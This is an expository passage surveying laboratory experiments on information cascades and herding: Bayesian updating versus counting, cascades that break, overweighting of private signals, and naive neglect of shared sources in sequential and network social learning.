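Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had groups of six students play the binary model for money. In each of 15 rounds the experimenters chose one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held one *a* and two *b*'s. The students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce to the group which urn they thought it came from. Each ball was a private signal that was right two times in three.

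In 56 rounds with these urns, the earlier announcements favoured one urn strongly enough that someone whose own ball pointed to the other urn should have ignored that ball. A cascade formed in 41 of those rounds. But if the third person started a cascade, only three people were left to follow, so the experiment could not show whether cascades last.

### Bayes' rule or counting

The students could have produced these cascades without calculating any probabilities. With these urns, the more likely urn is always the one that more of the balls point to, so someone who counts gets the same answer as someone who uses Bayes' rule.

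Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, added four *a* balls to each urn in some sessions to distinguish Bayesian updating from counting. Urn A then held six *a*'s and one *b*, and urn B held five *a*'s and two *b*'s. A draw of *a* multiplies the odds of urn A by only 1.2, while a draw of *b* halves them. After three *a*'s and one *b*, urn B is slightly more likely, although counting the draws favours urn A.

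Students in these sessions made the Bayesian choice 76 percent of the time when counting and Bayes' rule implied the same choice, but only 49 percent of the time when they implied different ones. Counting therefore probably explains some of the apparent success of Bayes' rule with the simpler urns.

Alevy and colleagues ran the same game with 54 students and with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, who were paid four times as much per correct guess. When Bayes' rule required people to ignore their own ball, the students did so 61 percent of the time and the professionals 49 percent. The professionals also joined significantly fewer wrong cascades, and the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. The professionals, too, made fewer Bayesian choices when counting gave the wrong answer, 42 percent compared with 76 percent otherwise.

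Overall, 55 of the 245 decisions to follow the crowd against one's own ball were wrong, or 22 percent.

The professionals' reluctance to follow others may have been reasonable. Alevy and colleagues count a choice as Bayesian if it would be best when nobody makes mistakes, but people do make mistakes. Suppose that people announce the opposite of what their ball indicates one time in five. Each early announcement is then right only 60 percent of the time, and two matching ones give odds of 2.25 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. That barely outweighs a contrary ball, which gives odds of 2 to 1 the other way. If people do this one time in four, someone who draws a contrary ball should follow it instead of the announcements.

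### Telling a herd from a cascade

Counting announcements cannot show whether people who agree are ignoring their own evidence or have evidence that points the same way. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, solved this by asking people for a decision rule before they saw their signals.

The game resembles the queue described earlier, in which action A is right if everyone's random numbers add up to more than zero. Here the numbers run from −10 to 10. Each person sees all the earlier choices and names a cutoff before receiving her number, then takes action A if the number is above the cutoff. A person who names a cutoff of −10 is in a cascade, because she will choose A whatever her number. With a cutoff of −8 she will probably choose A, but a number below −8 would change her action.

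In theory, people in this game form herds but never cascades. In a run of A choices, the cutoffs are 0, −5, −7.5, −8.75 and so on. Each cutoff halves the remaining distance to −10 without reaching it, so the fourth person in such a run chooses differently only about 6 percent of the time. To explain their subjects' choices, Çelen and Kariv estimated a model that allows for errors in earlier decisions.

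### Cascades that break

In longer sequences, people's errors can break cascades. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA guess in turn, with signals that were correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9. In theory, almost every sequence should enter a cascade within the first few choices and stay in it. Every sequence produced a run of choices that should have been a cascade, but nearly all of these runs broke.

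| Chance that a signal is right | People in sequence | Sequences | Sequences whose first cascade never broke | Average number of cascades per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 |

Better signals make cascades more stable. In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, the first cascade lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences, each with 20 people.

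The breaks carried information, since the person who broke a cascade had a contrary signal in 84 percent of cases. After a break, people followed their own signals about three quarters of the time. Wrong cascades replaced broken correct ones less than 6 percent of the time, while correct cascades replaced broken wrong ones more than 21 percent of the time. Crowds therefore became more accurate as the sequences went on, which the standard model rules out once a cascade has begun.

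Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Someone who believes with probability π that A is right chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. Everybody knows that others make mistakes of this kind. Someone with a contrary signal is closer to indifference than someone whose signal agrees with the crowd, and so breaks away more often. Every choice therefore reveals a little about the signal behind it, and the public belief converges to the truth.

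The model fits much better if people also give their own signals too much weight. In the best estimates, λ is 4.23 and people treat their own signal as if it were about two and a half signals. If signals are right two times in three, a contrary signal counts as odds of 5.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, enough to outweigh two earlier choices together worth odds of 4 to 1. Even in this model, choices never become perfectly accurate, because someone who is certain of the answer still chooses wrongly 1.4 percent of the time.

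### How much evidence it takes to follow others

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data from 13 such experiments, which gave enough data to measure the value of following others instead of deriving it from a theory. For each combination of experiment, earlier choices and private signal, Weizsäcker calculated how often the signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, people in that situation should contradict it, whatever the reasons for the others' choices.

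The average person followed others against their own signal only if the odds that the signal was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 would have justified it. When following others was best, people earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that part of this result came from the method. Their dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people overlaps Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent. Many situations occur only a few times, so luck in the draws can make a signal look much better or worse than it was. Participants knew the true chances from the instructions and could not have known how the draws would turn out.

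To check how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood one another correctly but made occasional mistakes. By Weizsäcker's measure, these players followed others in only 61 percent of the cases where they should have. The figure was 88 percent when the known probabilities of the urns and signals replaced the observed frequencies. The original method therefore makes these players appear biased when they are not.

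After the same correction to the real data, people contradicted their own signals half the time when the chance that the signal was wrong reached 61 percent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Weizsäcker had put this threshold at 68 percent. When people should have followed others, they made the best choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have brought. When they should have followed their own signals, they earned 93 percent. The bias is still statistically clear, but it reduces people's earnings much less than in Weizsäcker's analysis.

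### Strong signals and weak ones

In nearly all these experiments everyone's signals were equally good, so the data could not show whether people follow others too readily when their own evidence is better than the crowd's. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, tested this by adding subjects whose guesses nobody else saw. They watched seven people guess in turn, each with a signal that was right 67 percent of the time, while their own signals were right 57, 67 or 86 percent of the time.

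A run of guesses from the seven gave at most as much evidence as two of their signals, or odds of about 4 to 1. A signal that is right 86 percent of the time gives odds of 6 to 1, so a subject with one should never follow the crowd against it. But when the guesses against such a signal outnumbered those for it by at least four, the average subject followed the majority. These subjects would have done better if they had not seen the others' guesses.

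Subjects with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake. When a single guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find the causes. When subjects saw other people's signals instead of their guesses, they still gave up their own strong signals too easily, so part of the problem was that they combined evidence badly. When they saw guesses from computers programmed to follow Bayes' rule, they gave up strong signals even more easily, but handled weaker ones fairly well after short runs of contrary guesses. When the guesses came from people again, subjects clung to their weaker signals. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that subjects underestimated how much attention other people pay to their own signals.

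Individuals also differed a great deal. In the first experiment, the unobserved subjects split almost equally into those who learned successfully, those who followed the crowd too much and those who relied too much on their own signals. An average bias can therefore hide opposite biases in different people.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

In 2010 Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a different kind of mistake. Their agents are rational except that they assume each earlier choice depended only on that person's private signal, overlooking that earlier people also watched those before them.

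In Lee's problem, where each choice reveals the chooser's exact belief, we can trace the result step by step. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the log odds that each private signal gives for state 1. A naive agent adds all the earlier choices to her own signal:

| Person | What she adds up | Resulting log odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | s₁ | s₁ |
| Second | s₂ + first choice | s₁ + s₂ |
| Third | s₃ + first two choices | 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃ |
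| Fourth | s₄ + first three choices | 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄ |

A Bayesian fourth person would weight all four signals equally, but a naive one counts the first signal four times, once from the first choice, once from the second and twice from the third. The weight on the first signal doubles with each further person and always equals the combined weight on all the other signals.

Suppose that each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and that the first six favour states 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. A Bayesian sixth person would put the odds at 5.4 to 1 in favour of state 0. A naive sixth person counts the six signals 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times respectively. Her net count is 16 − 8 − 4 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4 signals for state 1, so she puts the odds at about 30 to 1 in favour of that state.

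Later signals can at most cancel out the first, and only if they all contradict it. The naive crowd therefore ends up favouring whatever the first signal favoured. It is right 70 percent of the time, no better than one person alone, yet it becomes almost certain of its answer. A Bayesian crowd in the same problem always learns the truth. If signals vary continuously, the second and third can outweigh the first, but later ones add little. With normal errors, the whole naive crowd is only as accurate as three people who share their signals.

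Every choice here reveals a signal perfectly, unlike in a cascade, but people misread the choices and the crowd grows more confident without limit. Giving people finer choices therefore does not prevent this growth in confidence.

### Whether people make this mistake

Naive and Bayesian people are hard to tell apart in an ordinary queue, since both imitate. Eyster, Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker designed a game in which the two types behave differently. Four people move at a time and see the choices of those who moved in earlier periods.

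Suppose people choose in groups of four and see all earlier groups' choices. If choices reveal beliefs, the first group's choices reveal four signals. Each person in the second group adds those signals to her own, so the second group's choices contain the first group's signals four times. A Bayesian in the third group adds up the second group's choices and subtracts the first group's choices three times, so that each early signal counts once. This means she must move away from the early choices. A naive person adds up all the choices and counts the early signals five times. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Through Imitation* that subjects rarely moved away from earlier choices, and that on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

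Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, recruited 1,040 people online and put them in sequences of 40. Each person guessed which of two states was true after receiving a reading that averaged 1 in one state and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. Each person also saw each earlier guess with probability 25 percent in sparse networks and 75 percent in dense ones. There were 130 networks of each kind.

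Extra links make naive people less accurate, because more of the guesses each person sees rest on the same few early guesses. Dasaratha and He calculate that the fortieth naive person would be right 88 percent of the time in a sparse network and 78 percent in a dense one. A Bayesian in that position would be right at least 97 percent of the time in the dense network, so a sparse network could improve a Bayesian's accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

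A person alone would be right 69.15 percent of the time. The last eight people in each sequence improved on this by 8.73 percentage points in sparse networks and by 4.12 points in dense ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if density made no difference. These people went against their own readings almost equally often in the two kinds of network (138 and 136 times), but when they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks and 71 percent in dense ones.

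Dasaratha and He also ran a version in which the people observed had seen nobody else, so their guesses were independent. In this version more links improved accuracy, from 68.2 percent among people who saw a quarter of the earlier guesses to 72.5 percent among people who saw three quarters. This supports the explanation that dense networks do harm because people miss the overlap between guesses, not because a long list of guesses confuses them.

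However, these people went against their own readings only 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. They relied too little on others, and when they did rely on them, they counted some evidence twice. People in both kinds of network therefore did much worse than a Bayesian crowd, and worse than a naive one.

### Misjudging how many others copy

Naive agents think nobody copies. In 2016 Aislinn Bohren studied a more general mistake, in which people know that some others copy but are wrong about how many.

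For example, suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time. Half the people cannot see anyone else and follow their own signals, while the other half copy the crowd, which is choosing A. Nobody can tell which people are which. Then 85 percent of people choose A if it is right, and 65 percent choose it if it is wrong.

Someone who knows that half the people copy can eventually tell these two cases apart by watching. Someone who thinks that only 10 percent copy expects 73 percent to choose A if it is right and 37 percent if it is wrong. If A is wrong, she sees 65 percent choose it, which is much closer to 73 than to 37, so she becomes ever more certain that A is right. In this example, a wrong crowd becomes permanent if people think that fewer than about 28 percent copy.

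People can also overestimate copying. Someone who thinks that 90 percent of people copy expects 97 percent to choose A if A is right and 93 percent if it is wrong. If A is right, she sees only 85 percent choose it, and takes the many dissenters as strong evidence against A. Once the crowd has switched to the other action, people misread dissent from that action in the same way, so beliefs never settle. In this example, that happens if people think that more than about 69 percent copy.

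Between these limits, the crowd learns the truth even though its beliefs about copying are wrong. Bohren proves more generally that large errors in either direction prevent learning, but that people still learn the truth if their view of others is approximately correct.

### Mistakes that help the crowd

People who put too much faith in their own evidence can benefit everyone else, because they ignore the herd and so their actions reveal their signals. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in 2001 that this may explain why overconfidence persists. These overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs, fail more often than people who follow the herd.

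Suppose that private signals are right 70 percent of the time and that one person in a hundred is overconfident and always follows her own. Everyone else eventually learns the truth from these people, so the group averages about 99.7 percent accuracy. The overconfident are right only 70 percent of the time. Bernardo and Welch find that the best share of overconfident people depends on the size of the group, how overconfident those people are and how accurate private signals are.

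Itai Arieli and co-authors showed in 2025 that a crowd can also do better if its members slightly underrate one another's signals, a bias the researchers call condescension. To see why, suppose again in the binary model that everyone's signal is right 70 percent of the time and that people follow their own signals in a tie. Everyone knows how the others decide and can therefore infer the signals behind their choices, but everyone overrates or underrates the accuracy of those signals.

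| Accuracy people attribute to others' signals | Lead at which copying starts | Average number of people who use their own signals | Crowd ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 70% (correct) | 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% |
| 60% | 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% |
| 55% | 5 | 12.1 | 98.6% |
| 50% | Never | Everyone | 70.0% |

People who think others' signals are right 60 percent of the time need three of them to outweigh their own, so each cascade rests on more evidence. If people slightly overrate others' signals, everyone copies the first person, just as they do when the first person's signal really is slightly better. If people think others' signals are worthless, they never copy and the benefit disappears. Arieli and co-authors find more generally that mild condescension, meaning slightly underrating others' signals, improves outcomes, while underrating them too much or overrating them makes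 outcomes worse.

Goeree and colleagues estimated that people put extra weight on their private signals, which works in the same direction. A person who counts her own signal as two and a half signals copies others only when one option leads by at least three signals. If each signal is right two times in three, cascades that start at a lead of three are right 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent at a lead of two.

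Random choice can also help a crowd learn the truth. In probability matching, a person chooses each option as often as she thinks it is right, so someone who is 70 percent sure of A chooses it 70 percent of the time. She is then right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she always chose A. But a crowd of such people would behave like the diners described earlier whose private liking for A varies evenly from −1 to 1, and that crowd learns the truth. Subjects in the long sequences chose less randomly than this. Goeree and colleagues estimate that someone who is 70 percent sure chooses the option she thinks is more likely to be right 84 percent of the time.

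### Watching the same people repeatedly

Most of the experiments so far let people act once in each round. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri placed people in networks of seven, gave each person one signal and let them guess repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' guesses. They estimated that about 10 percent of participants in Indian villages and about 50 percent of Mexican university students reasoned like Bayesians. The others behaved as if they followed the majority of the latest guesses they could see, a rule that counts the same evidence repeatedly.

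Agranov and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's guesses does harm when there is no need to imitate. In their experiment, 606 people guessed the colour of an urn in each of 20 rounds, and everyone received a new signal, right 60 percent of the time, after each guess. In one treatment, people in groups of eight saw all their group's signals. In another, they also saw one another's guesses. A Bayesian needs only to count the signals and learns nothing more from the guesses. Someone who treats the guesses as independent evidence should do worse when they can see them.

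People who saw others' guesses as well as the signals chose correctly about 5 percent more often. The gain was clearest when the two colours had come up almost equally often. People then chose the colour with more signals 73 percent of the time without the guesses and 79 percent with them. When the signals clearly favoured one colour, people almost entirely ignored others' guesses.

Imitation helped because people count badly, and an average of several people's counts is better than one. It helped both high and low scorers on a short intelligence test. Among the low scorers, those who responded most to others when the signals were close were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the rest. People who copy more may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the difference between treatments.

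Agranov and colleagues also ran treatments in which people saw the others' guesses but not their signals. They did better than people who saw only their own signals and worse than people who saw everyone's. In these treatments, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, but when signals were public, the larger groups were right about 10 percent more often. Harel and colleagues had proved that adding people does little to speed up long-run learning from actions, though their result concerns Bayesian agents and a horizon much longer than 20 rounds.

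A simple rule reproduces all these patterns. In each round, a person combines the tally of signals she can see with the latest guess of one other group member, chosen at random, then makes a noisy choice between the two colours. Three numbers describe each person: the weight she puts on signals, the weight she puts on the other member's guess, and how much less a given lead in the tally counts when the record is long.

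The benefit of watching others may depend on group size. In a 2020 experiment by Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini with groups of two, seeing the other member's guesses did not significantly affect accuracy.

### Which mistakes are well established

The best-supported finding is that people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them little. This holds both when people choose one after another and when groups guess repeatedly, and it explains why cascades break when signals are weak and mostly last when signals are strong. The assumption that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is rational fails in every large dataset described here, including that of Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, who found the smallest departures from it in the pooled experiments.

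There is also good evidence, from several experimental designs, that people overlook shared sources. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found the same mistake in an experiment with no strategic element, where subjects received overlapping reports. It is less clear how completely people overlook the overlap. In a queue where everyone sees all the earlier choices, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that many subjects responded correctly to predecessors whom they took to be rational. The mistake was more common when the pattern of who had seen whom was complicated. Dasaratha and He's experiment cannot distinguish complete from partial neglect, because both make learning worse in dense networks.

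Researchers still disagree about how much people overweight their own signals. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues corrected the method, the estimated threshold fell from 2:1 to about 1.6:1. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found almost no bias. Roberta De Filippis and co-authors found in 2022 that people overweight their signals only when these conflict with what others have done. March and Ziegelmeyer found that people with strong signals underweight them. It is therefore not safe to assume that people generally trust themselves too much. They may do so mainly when their evidence is no better than that of the people they watch.

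The cause is also disputed. Goeree and colleagues compared a model in which people misjudge how error-prone others are with one in which they give their own signal too much weight. The second fitted far better, and once overweighting was included, people's estimates of others' errors were close to correct. March and Ziegelmeyer instead traced the overweighting of weak and medium signals to wrong expectations about how others choose, the explanation that this comparison had ruled out. If they are right, people could learn better from seeing how others actually behave, but if people misweigh evidence, even perfect knowledge of others would not correct the mistake.
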